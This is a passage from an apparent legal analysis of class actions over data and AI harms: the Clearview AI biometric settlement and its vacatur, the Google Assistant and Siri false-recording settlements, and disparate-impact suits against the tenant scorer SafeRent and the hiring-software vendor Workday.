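In Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019), a case about a theme park that took a teenager's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over a violation of the Act without showing any further injury. A class therefore doesn't have to prove how losing control of a face or fingerprint affected each member, which might otherwise have been the largest individual question. Consent didn't have to be examined person by person either, because Clearview had asked nobody for it. Coleman found commonality easily, and no objector disputed predominance.

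Federal courts still require a concrete injury, and in one early suit this led the two sides to swap their usual positions. The plaintiffs had tailored their claim to keep it in state court. Clearview, which wanted a federal court, argued that its alleged violations did involve concrete harm. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, disagreed with Clearview and then refused to reconsider, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court will not reconsider sending biometric privacy suit against Clearview AI*.

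### Counting scans or counting people

The Act sets damages for each violation but doesn't say whether an employer who scans the same worker's finger every morning commits one violation or many. Latrina Cothron, a store manager, raised the question in a suit against the hamburger chain White Castle. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that each unauthorised scan is a separate violation. White Castle warned that a jury could award $17 billion, but the court refused to rehear the case, as Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court Refuses to Reconsider BIPA Ruling* (2023) reports. The majority invited the legislature to address excessive damages.

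Illinois amended its biometric law in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method owes her "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies if it repeatedly discloses her data to the same recipient.

*Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) describes a case that shows how much this matters. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad made him scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. The table shows the value of his claim both ways, then does the same for a hypothetical class of 100 drivers with the same record.

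| Method of counting | Sum per violation | Clay alone | 100 such drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | $1,000 | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Per scan | $5,000 | $7.5 million | $750 million |
| Per person | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Per person | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The amendment does not specify whether it covers lawsuits already under way. On 1 April 2026, in Clay v. Union Pacific, the Seventh Circuit held that it does cover them, and reversed three trial-court decisions that had held otherwise. Illinois courts generally apply a change to pending cases if it affects only the remedy. The appeals court put the amendment in that category because it limited only what a plaintiff could recover and did not change companies' duties. The court also noted that under the Act a winning plaintiff "may" recover damages, so no plaintiff had been guaranteed a particular sum. The judges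 read Cothron as a ruling on when a claim arises, which left open how many awards a plaintiff could collect.

Lawyers expect settlements to shrink as a result, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). But the Seventh Circuit was only predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and its prediction binds federal trial judges, not state ones. Several state courts had already ruled the other way, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have good reason to prefer state court. The ruling may also push some cases there by shrinking the claims, because federal courts usually take class actions of this kind only if more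 than $5 million is at stake.

The amendment would help Clearview less than it helps a railroad. If Clearview's database included five million Illinois residents, one recovery of $1,000 each would total $5 billion, more than twenty times the company's estimated value in the settlement. Duffy and colleagues point out that the limit on disclosures applies separately to each recipient, and that the amendment does not expressly limit recovery for profiting from biometric data. A company that sold searches to many customers could face additional claims on both grounds, although a judge might reduce a ruinous total as disproportionate.

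### A share of the company in place of cash

The plaintiffs' claims were worth billions on paper, but Clearview was a start-up with hardly any money to pay them. When mediation began in 2022, the plaintiffs insisted on a large payment and Clearview said it could not afford one. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, examined the company's finances and agreed with Clearview. He doubted that it had enough money to reach the end of a trial. If it went bankrupt, investors whose loans were secured by its technology would be paid before the class.

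The talks failed, and when they resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a stake in the business. In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) calls the result a "future stakes settlement", a new way for plaintiffs' lawyers to recover something from companies that cannot pay a judgment. There was a loose precedent in 2002, when the Seventh Circuit approved a settlement that gave a class its own corporation, with assets from the defendant.

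Clearview's class would have received money equal to the value of 23 percent of the company as of September 2023, reduced by later investment in the same way as the founders' holdings. Sidney Schenkier, a retired magistrate judge, would have looked after the stake as settlement master. Any of four events could have turned it into cash:

- Clearview sold shares to the public.
- Clearview merged with another company or sold itself.
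- Schenkier sold the class's right to a third party at a reasonable price.
- Schenkier demanded 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, which he could do until 30 September 2027.

The class's lawyers put Clearview's value at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The revenue option, the only one that did not depend on finding a buyer or investors, may have been worth much less. To produce $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue over two and a half years, or about $120 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up valued at $225 million. Coleman approved the deal without seeing the revenue figures, and Hamilton told her to review them if the parties reach a similar agreement.

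### Who would have been paid

The lawyers' fee was 39.1 percent of whatever the class received, or about $20.2 million at the settlement's estimated value. That would have left roughly $31.5 million for class members, before administrative costs.

The administrator could not write to class members directly, so it bought online advertisements and search listings and issued a press release. It estimated that these reached about 70 percent of American adults, and it expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. At the settlement's estimated value, the average payment would have been between about $250 and $485. If the database held 200 million Americans, even the higher number of claims would mean that only one person in 1,600 had applied, a tiny fraction of the claims rate in the Anthropic settlement. If all 200 million had claimed, the average payment would have fallen to about 16 cents.

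Payments would also have varied by state, although Clearview had treated all the claimants alike. A claimant who had lived in Illinois during the relevant years would receive ten shares, a claimant from California, New York or Virginia would receive five, and anyone else would receive one. If 20,000 people claimed from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from the rest of the country, claimants in the three groups would get about $788, $394 and $79 each, respectively.

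Facebook also faced a BIPA class action, over face-tagging software that suggested names for people in users' photographs, but it could afford to settle in cash. It agreed to pay $650 million, and an appeals court upheld the settlement in 2022. The class consisted of Facebook's own users in Illinois, whom it could contact directly. Coleman cited this settlement, along with payments of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap, to show that a 23 percent stake in Clearview was a good result. Each of the larger companies had given up less than 1 percent of its value.

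The comparison shows how large a burden the deal would have been for Clearview, but it is a poor measure of what the class would have received. The stake was worth less than a twelfth of Facebook's payment and had to cover people in every state. The Act sets the same damages for violations by rich and poor companies, but what people recover depends on what the defendant can pay.

### Objections from the states

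The class settlement would not have required Clearview to change its conduct. The main restrictions on its business came from a separate case that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never again to give private companies access to its database, except in compliance with BIPA, and to deny Illinois agencies access for five years. It also had to let Illinois residents upload a photograph and ask it to block search results that showed them. The class plaintiffs had won one earlier concession, a 2021 agreement by Clearview to stop distributing Illinois residents' biometric data.

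The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia urged Coleman to reject the settlement. They argued that it would let the company carry on as before, that class members might never receive any money and that the lawyers' fee was too high. But they did not want to bar the police from using the database. On appeal, the coalition grew to 24 states and the District of Columbia, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states wanted the court to require an injunction or, failing that, a way for everyone in the country to opt out of the database.

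Some class members objected because the deal would pay them more if Clearview sold more searches, so they would profit from the practice they had sued to stop. One wrote that she did not care if Clearview went bankrupt and wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped".

Coleman answered that a settlement cannot provide a remedy that the plaintiffs had little chance of winning. Only four states' laws offered any basis for an injunction. BIPA was by far the strongest, but it does not govern conduct outside Illinois, and the ACLU had already obtained most of the relief available under it. The objectors had not identified any law that Clearview was currently breaking. She thought legislatures should decide whether to restrict the technology, and noted that Clearview had extended its opt-out to twelve states as they passed data-protection laws. She also replied that courts in the circuit routinely allow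 fees of 30 percent or more.

She was also reassured that only sixteen people objected and 1,008 opted out. These low numbers are weak evidence that the class approved, because most people could not have known whether they were in the database, and the expected value of a single share was too small to make reading the terms worthwhile.

### Nobody to bargain for the rest of the country

Two of the objectors, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated Coleman's approval, but for a narrower reason than the states had hoped. Hamilton, writing for three judges, saw nothing inherently wrong with paying a class in equity or leaving out an injunction. The alternative to an uncertain stake in Clearview was probably the company's bankruptcy. He called the moral objection thoughtful but gave it little weight in this case because the privacy claims behind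 it were untested. In a footnote he discussed Schaack's suggestion of a market where class members with qualms could sell their shares to others.

Hamilton could not accept how the parties had divided the money. Every dollar that went to an Illinois resident came from somebody else in the class, yet everyone who approved the split on the class's behalf came from one of the four favoured states. People from the other states had neither a representative nor a lawyer of their own. Hamilton thought Illinois residents probably deserved more because they had the best claims, and that equal shares would have been unfair to them. But because nobody had bargained for people from the other states, he could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio or three to one would have been fairer.

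All eight of the original class representatives had refused to endorse the deal. Some of their lawyers preferred an injunction without payment, and others wanted to bankrupt Clearview or pursue its customers. Lead counsel replaced the eight with four new plaintiffs a month before asking Coleman for preliminary approval. Hamilton also called this substitution a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to consider the reasons for it if another settlement reaches her.

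The defect is fairly easy to repair. The people outside the four states need a separate representative with a separate lawyer, though not one for each state. They will not be in a strong position, because their main claim is unjust enrichment, the argument that Clearview should hand over profits it had no right to make. The rules on unjust enrichment differ so much between states that a court would be unlikely to certify them as a single class for trial. Their best leverage is that Clearview wants a nationwide release, which it cannot get without them. Future settlements over AI harms may have the same problem where a few states have strong statutes and the others have none.

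The case went back to Coleman, and the parties do not appear to have announced a new deal by early December 2026. Clearview is also contesting a fine from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. The American settlement would not have required the company to delete any photographs.

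## Voice assistants that recorded by mistake: the Google and Apple settlements

Google and Apple recorded people by accident, unlike Anthropic and Clearview, which took books and photographs deliberately. The software that listens for "Hey Google" or "Hey Siri" mistook other sounds for the phrase. The lawsuits over these recordings come closest so far to a completed class action over a model's own errors. Claimants received payments from Apple's $95 million settlement in January 2026, and a judge approved Google's $68 million settlement that October.

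### How the mistake happens

An assistant that responds to a spoken phrase has to listen all the time. In *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* (2023), Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who sits on the federal trial court for northern California, summarised the plaintiffs' account of how Google's assistant works. The device records short snippets of sound in its own memory and continually overwrites them. When it detects the phrase, it switches to "active listening" and sends audio to Google. A "false accept" occurs when it does this although nobody said the phrase or pressed a button to activate the assistant. The plaintiffs alleged that Google kept recordings from false accepts and used them to improve its software and target advertising.

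No detector can avoid such mistakes altogether, because it has to recognise the phrase in many accents and over background noise. A stricter detector responds to fewer sounds that merely resemble the phrase, but it also ignores more genuine commands. Millions of devices run much the same software, so every owner faces a small risk. If each of 30 million devices woke by mistake once a month, Google would receive about a million unintended recordings a day, but a home with one device would account for only twelve a year.

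It is unclear how often voice assistants record by mistake. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS examined more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and found 153 that the software had made by mistake, according to PPC Land (2026). That is up to 15 percent of the recordings, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary device makes this error, because the sample leaves out all the hours when the device correctly sent nothing.

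### Wiretaps, privacy and broken promises

Asif Kumandan, Melissa Spurr and Spurr's child sued Google in July 2019, and other plaintiffs soon joined them. The plaintiffs relied on the federal Wiretap Act, which prohibits intercepting private conversations, and the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits a service from disclosing the messages it stores. They also relied on a California law that requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation, and on privacy protections in the state's constitution and case law. They accused Google of breaking its contract with users, which included its privacy policy, and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer statute.

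The privacy laws offered far more money because they provide statutory damages of at least $10,000 for each victim under the Wiretap Act and $5,000 per violation under California's recording law. At $5,000 each, 30 million people would claim $150 billion. Google argued in 2020 that users should expect such technology to sometimes activate unintentionally, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*.

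In 2022 the plaintiffs asked Freeman to certify three classes:

- a privacy class of people whose home devices had saved a false accept to their Google account
- a class of people whose recordings Google had shared with a human reviewer
- a purchaser class of everyone who had bought a Google-made device, such as a Home speaker or a Pixel phone.

The first two proposed classes failed because of a drafting mistake. The lawyers had limited both to people who had switched on a setting called Voice & Audio Activity, believing it created the logs that would identify class members. They had confused it with another setting, and none of their plaintiffs belonged to either class as defined. In their final brief they asked Freeman to substitute the other setting. She called this a "Hail Mary" and refused, because Google had not had a fair chance to respond. A month later she also refused to let them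 file a new motion, according to Mealey's *Google Assistant Privacy Plaintiffs Can't File New Class Certification Motion* (2023).

Freeman therefore never decided whether people whom an assistant had recorded by mistake could sue as a class, but her order shows how hard it would have been for them to do so. The purchasers also wanted to rely on the privacy laws, but she refused because those laws protect only conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. A court would have to ask where each conversation took place, who was present, whose voice the device captured and whether the speaker noticed its indicator light. The lawyers argued that people at home share an expectation of privacy, which might have helped the privacy class but could not help purchasers who carried their phones everywhere.

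The mistaken recordings were also hard to find. Google said that its logs could not identify every false accept, so someone would have to listen to the audio, the vast majority of which it had deleted. Deleting the audio protects users from further intrusion but also destroys the evidence they would need to prove that Google had recorded them.

### Suing over the price instead

The purchaser class avoided these questions by claiming a different injury. Its members argued that they had paid too much for their devices because Google broke its promise to record only when they deliberately used the Assistant. On this theory, the loss occurs when the buyer purchases the device, so she need not show that it ever recorded her by mistake or that she used it in a private place.

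Google had given all the buyers the same terms and privacy policy, so a court could decide what Google had promised for all of them at once. The plaintiffs' experts proposed to measure the overpayment, or price premium, with a survey. Respondents would choose between devices with different features and prices, and the experts would use those choices to estimate how much less people would pay if they knew how the Assistant worked. If buyers would have paid $97 for a $100 device, for example, each lost $3, and 30 million buyers lost $90 million in total.

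Google objected that nobody had yet carried out the survey and that some buyers had suffered no loss because they knew about false accepts. It had warned on one of its web pages that "audio might be saved if your device incorrectly detects an activation". Freeman ruled that the plaintiffs needed only a sound method at that stage, and that Google had not shown that any class member had read the warning before buying. In December 2022 she certified the purchaser class for the contract claim and the part of the unfair-competition claim that depended on Google's broken promises.

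The class still needed evidence of mistakes, but it could use evidence about the system as a whole. The plaintiffs wanted experts to check more than 20 million queries for errors, while Google offered 12,500, according to the same court's *Order re Modified Sampling Protocol*.

The price theory does not fit the complaint well. Kumandan, who had bought a Pixel phone, could represent the class even though Google had never shared a recording of him with a human reviewer. Google had shared recordings of Spurr, and Freeman accepted that this was a concrete injury, but Spurr was not a purchaser because her husband had bought their speaker. The class also had to give up the fixed sums in the privacy statutes. A price premium is much easier to prove for millions of people than a privacy violation, but it comes to a few dollars rather than $5,000.

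Even the contract claim was uncertain. In early 2025 Google asked Freeman to decide the case without a trial, arguing that it had never "explicitly promise[d]" to record only when prompted, according to the Daily Journal's *Google seeks to dismiss privacy class action over voice recordings* (2025). The two sides settled before she ruled.

Apple has since settled a separate case brought by buyers of recent iPhones, who complained that the company had delayed promised improvements to Siri. They can receive $25 a device, or up to $95 if few people claim, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase was a natural basis for this claim because a late feature affects all the buyers it was promised to, whereas a mistaken recording may affect somebody who never bought anything. Plaintiffs have also brought purchase-based claims against chatbot makers.

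### The two settlements

In 2019, Fumiko Lopez and other Siri users sued Apple over accidental recordings, and Judge Jeffrey White approved their settlement in October 2025, according to Lowey Dannenberg's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. Judge Freeman gave final approval to Google's settlement over its Assistant on 13 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

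| | Google Assistant | Apple's Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $68 million | $95 million |
| Who could claim | Buyers of Google-made devices, and people in users' households whom the Assistant had recorded by mistake | Owners of Siri devices that had activated by mistake during a private conversation |
| Proof | Receipt for buyers, sworn statement for people recorded | Sworn statement |
| Limit | Three purchased devices | Five devices, at up to $20 each |
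| Claims | About 1.49 million | About 2.2 to 2.4 million |
| Payment per device | $18 to $80 (estimates) | $8.02 |
| Lawyers' fees and other costs | $23.7 million, plus administration | About $35 million, including administration |

Google's settlement includes a privacy class, although Judge Freeman had refused to certify one for trial. A judge can certify such a class for settlement because a settlement removes the need to try each member's claim. The class includes users and members of their households whom the Assistant recorded by mistake, as well as those whose recordings went to outside reviewers.

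The settlement divides the money by points. A buyer receives four points for each device, up to three devices, while a person whom the Assistant recorded receives one point, however often it happened. If a woman bought three speakers and they recorded both her and her flatmate, she can collect 13 points and the flatmate one. This reflects the strength of their claims in court, since Freeman had certified only the purchasers, but it pays less for the more serious injury, being recorded, which is what led to the lawsuit.

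Freeman awarded the lawyers about $22.7 million, the full third of the fund they had requested. The lawyers in the Anthropic case received a much smaller share but more than four times as much money. Freeman overruled all seven objections and halved the named plaintiffs' awards to $5,000 each. The administrator cannot pay anyone until she enters a final judgment and any appeals are over.

### Swearing that a device was listening

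Claimants in the Apple settlement had to swear that Siri had activated unintentionally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Even someone Siri recorded repeatedly can't honestly swear to this unless she noticed it happen, for example because her phone lit up in the middle of an argument. A dishonest claimant risks little by lying, because an administrator can check whether she owned an iPhone but has almost no way to check what it recorded in 2017.

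Google's privacy claimants faced a similar difficulty. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) required them to give the device's serial number and declare, under penalty of perjury, that a false accept had captured their words or that an outside reviewer had received them. Google was far better placed to know either fact. The administrator could ask for more proof, but it is hard to see what most people could provide.

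Self-certification is still better than requiring a copy of the recording, which hardly anyone could have provided. Buyers could at least send a receipt, though some may no longer have one for a speaker bought in 2016.

The release also covers people who have no way of knowing that they were recorded. A teenager whom the kitchen speaker recorded without her noticing, for example, belongs to Google's privacy class and gives up her claim. The settlement provided for emails to Google's account holders, but other members of their households had to hear about it from them or from publicity.

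### Seventy cents per user

Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that only 3 to 5 percent of eligible Apple customers would file claims. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) reports 2.19 million claims from 85.2 million eligible users, or 2.6 percent. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports 2.4 million claims, which would be 2.8 percent.

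After costs, the fund had about $60 million left, which paid $8.02 each for about 7.5 million devices, or just over three per claimant. On these figures, the share of eligible users who claimed was slightly below the forecast, although iDrop News suggests that payments fell below the $20 maximum because more people applied than expected. The full $20 was never likely, because the fund could have paid that much for only three million devices. Claims would have reached that number if about 1 percent of eligible users had applied.

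If the administrator had divided the $60 million among all 85.2 million users, each would have received about 70 cents, or 23 cents a device at three devices per user. The true average may be somewhat higher, because people with several devices had more reason to claim.

About $44.3 million of Google's settlement remains after the lawyers' fees and expenses and the plaintiffs' awards. Divided among 1.49 million claims, that would be just under $30 each, before administrative costs. Rijo gives a range of $18 to $56 per purchased device, while Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, reports that the administrator later estimated $32 to $80. In May 2025 Law360 put the purchaser class at 30 million people. If all of them shared the $44.3 million, they would receive at most $1.48 each, and the privacy class adds more people.

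The payment per claimed device is a poor measure of compensation because it depends heavily on how many people apply. Google's buyers can expect at least twice as much per device as Apple's claimants received, but nothing suggests that Google's mistakes did twice the harm. At the top of the administrator's range, someone who bought a Home Mini at its launch price of $49 would receive more than she paid, without having to return the speaker.

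The payment per eligible device is closer to what each company paid for exposing a customer to the risk. Whether 23 cents is too little depends on how often Siri recorded the average owner by mistake and how much each recording harmed her, and neither settlement established that. It may be more than was lost by the many people whose devices recorded nothing private, but even $40.10, the most that Apple's settlement paid anyone, is a token sum for someone whose conversation with her doctor was heard by a stranger.

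### What the companies had to change

Google did not agree to change its conduct. Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a web page explaining how customers can opt in to "Improve Siri" and what data Apple then stores, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. The deletion gives some relief to people who never filed a claim, but neither measure makes Siri less likely to activate by mistake.

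## Discriminatory scores: tenants against SafeRent and job applicants against Workday

SafeRent rates prospective tenants for landlords, and Workday sells software that helps employers sort job applications. Tenants and job applicants accused the companies of marking down people from protected groups. These suits are about how software evaluated people, unlike the cases over books, photographs and recordings. If the software evaluated everyone by the same method, it resembles the biased test that Justice Scalia thought would be suitable for a class action. The tenants settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and a five-year limit on scoring people with housing vouchers. The Workday case is far larger and still undecided. More than 15,000 people have joined its age discrimination claim, and in March 2027 a judge will consider whether they can continue as a group.

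### Proving discrimination without proving intent

Both groups of plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a rule that lets them show discrimination through a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the rule in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where a power company required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them already did well. The requirements shut out far more Black applicants than white ones. Congress later wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and in 2015 the Court confirmed that the rule also applies to housing.

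The plaintiffs have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiffs can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity. Age claims are easier to defend against, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

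Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and recommends 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that federal agencies use as a rule of thumb. The gap is about 4.6 standard deviations, and courts usually treat two or three as significant. The employer might answer that the tool predicts who will do the job well. The women could reply that it would predict this just as well if it ignored gaps in employment, and would then recommend 280 of them.

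All the women can use this evidence, so the claim seems well suited to a class. But the evidence shows only that women lost about 90 recommendations because of the tool, not which women would have received them. This matters when the court awards money. Someone who proves only disparate impact under Title VII cannot recover punitive damages or damages for distress, but she can ask for an injunction, and for back pay if she lost a job because of the practice. There is no fixed sum per violation like the ones that made the Anthropic and Clearview claims so large.

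### A tenant score that ignored housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 and planned to pay part of the rent with a housing voucher. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She offered references from earlier landlords, but the management company would not override the result.

A voucher holder typically pays about 30 percent of her income in rent, and a public agency pays the rest directly to the landlord. If her income is $1,500 a month and the rent is $2,000, she owes $450 and the agency owes $1,550. Her old credit-card debts have little bearing on whether the agency will pay its share. Louis and another Black tenant, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in federal court in 2022, alleging that the score was based on credit history and debts unrelated to rent and did not account for the voucher. They argued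 that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, violating the federal Fair Housing Act. They also sued under a Massachusetts law that protects voucher holders directly.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. The US Justice Department supported the tenants' reading of the housing law, and in July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. The two sides then settled without SafeRent admitting wrongdoing, and Kelley gave final approval in November 2024. Because the case ended before trial, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory or whether the tenants could have won class certification if SafeRent had opposed it.

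The class covered voucher holders in Massachusetts who had failed to get housing because of their SafeRent scores, including a subclass of Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent paid $2.275 million, roughly $1.2 million of it for the applicants and $1.1 million for their lawyers. The lawyers' share was almost half, compared with 6.8 percent in the Anthropic case. Lawyers can receive a larger share in civil-rights cases because the law often makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiffs' legal fees in addition to any damages. It does so because the damages alone would seldom attract a lawyer.

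SafeRent also agreed that for five years, anywhere in the country, it would stop giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers or recommending whether to accept them. It can introduce a new score for these applicants only if independent experts validate it. Landlords still receive the applicant's record, but they have to read it and decide for themselves.

The limits on scoring probably mattered more than the money. The payments went only to people in Massachusetts whom the score had already hurt. The limits required changing only one piece of software, but they protect future applicants in every state, and more than two million American households use federal vouchers.

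Still, it is unclear how many more voucher holders have found a home because of the limits. A landlord who sees a poor credit history may reject the applicant anyway or buy a score from one of SafeRent's competitors. The limits expire after five years, and Black and Hispanic renters without vouchers gain nothing from them.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody had read the applications, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

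The plaintiffs argue that Workday's software learns from past hiring and then relies on details that stand in for traits such as race or age. They don't claim that it looks up those traits directly. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) explains, for example, that a gap in employment may reflect an illness and that years of experience may reveal age. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

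His first difficulty was that Workday was not the employer that turned him down. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed his original complaint because he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an "employment agency", according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley tried again with two more theories, and in July 2024 Lin accepted one of them, that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* summarises the reasoning that a company could otherwise escape liability by delegating its hiring to someone else. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

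Under this theory, a vendor's liability depends on how much of the decision its software makes. Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet maker. If an employer sorted applicants by age in Excel and refused to interview the older ones, Excel's maker would not be the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software went beyond applying the employer's criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

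This theory makes a class action much easier because applicants can sue a single defendant. Suing each employer would mean hundreds of cases, and most applicants cannot tell which employers used AI. But the theory also gives Workday an argument against the class. If one employer let the software eliminate candidates and another ignored its scores, Workday may have been an agent of the first but not the second.

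The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, originally supported Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. Leah Cross, a former Amazon driver, challenged the closure of her case, but a judge ruled that she had no standing and suggested that she sue Amazon herself, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Job applicants can no longer expect a federal agency to bring a disparate-impact case for them, as one did over Wal-Mart's hiring test.

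### A group that members have to join

The age claim reached a first ruling on proceeding as a group well before the others because it follows a different procedure. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, uses the group-suit rules of federal wage law. These allow a collective action, which covers only people who opt in. Its members must be "similarly situated", but common questions do not have to predominate over individual ones.

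Judges in California usually assess a collective twice. At the first stage, the plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations that one policy affected them all, and if they succeed, the court only notifies people who might want to join. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective, and the judge then examines the record much more strictly.

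On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) defines this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

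Workday replied that it did not recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out which scores would count.

Workday also objected that some applicants were unqualified and others had received interviews. Lin thought this might matter for damages, but the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which even an applicant who would have been rejected anyway could suffer. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin rejected this objection too, reasoning that if the group was enormous, it was because the plaintiffs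 had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating on an enormous scale.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test Mobley passed as a "low bar". Lin had refused to make the test stricter as the parties exchanged more evidence, because a company could then withhold documents until it had won the ruling. Her order is therefore little evidence of whether the software is biased or whether the group will survive the second stage.

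Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, KCCR Radio reported, and more than 15,000 did. Even if only ten million people were eligible, a small fraction of Workday's estimate, only about one in 670 joined. The Siri settlement offered cash for filling in a short form, and only 2 or 3 percent of those eligible responded, while the Workday applicants were joining a lawsuit that might pay nothing. Those who didn't join keep their claims, unlike people who ignore the notice in an ordinary class action, but hardly any are likely to sue alone.

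### What the court decided in 2026

The claims of race, sex and disability discrimination need an ordinary class under Rule 23, and the plaintiffs were slow to ask for one. Their motion was due on 16 January 2026. A week earlier they requested six more months, saying that Workday had been late with its documents and that they had postponed "virtually all depositions", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Lin responded that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and raised the possibility of bringing in other counsel, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The criticism could hurt the lawyers when she considers whether they are adequate counsel for a class.

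In March Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. She relied partly on the EEOC's long-standing interpretation. Two federal appeals courts for other regions, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken Workday's view, according to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case was over, so it remains a serious risk for the plaintiffs. If they win at trial and the Ninth Circuit then sides with Workday, all 15,000 will lose the age claim.

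The plaintiffs also gained a useful claim under California law in June, when Lin ruled that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in discriminatory hiring on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer was also liable. She also ruled that the state's law could apply to people who lived and sought work elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its California headquarters. If California law covers all of Workday's applicants, the plaintiffs may avoid the split between strong and weak state claims that undid the Clearview settlement. Lin threw out one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiff had added without permission.

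A discovery ruling on 29 May did more damage to the plaintiffs' case. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their requests for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the employers under Workday's standard contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday release a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data. A year earlier, Lin had cited the same provision as a reason to think Workday could identify applicants for the notice.

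The plaintiffs had already sent subpoenas to some employers, who told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to find a solution. She did order Workday to hand over records about its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire.

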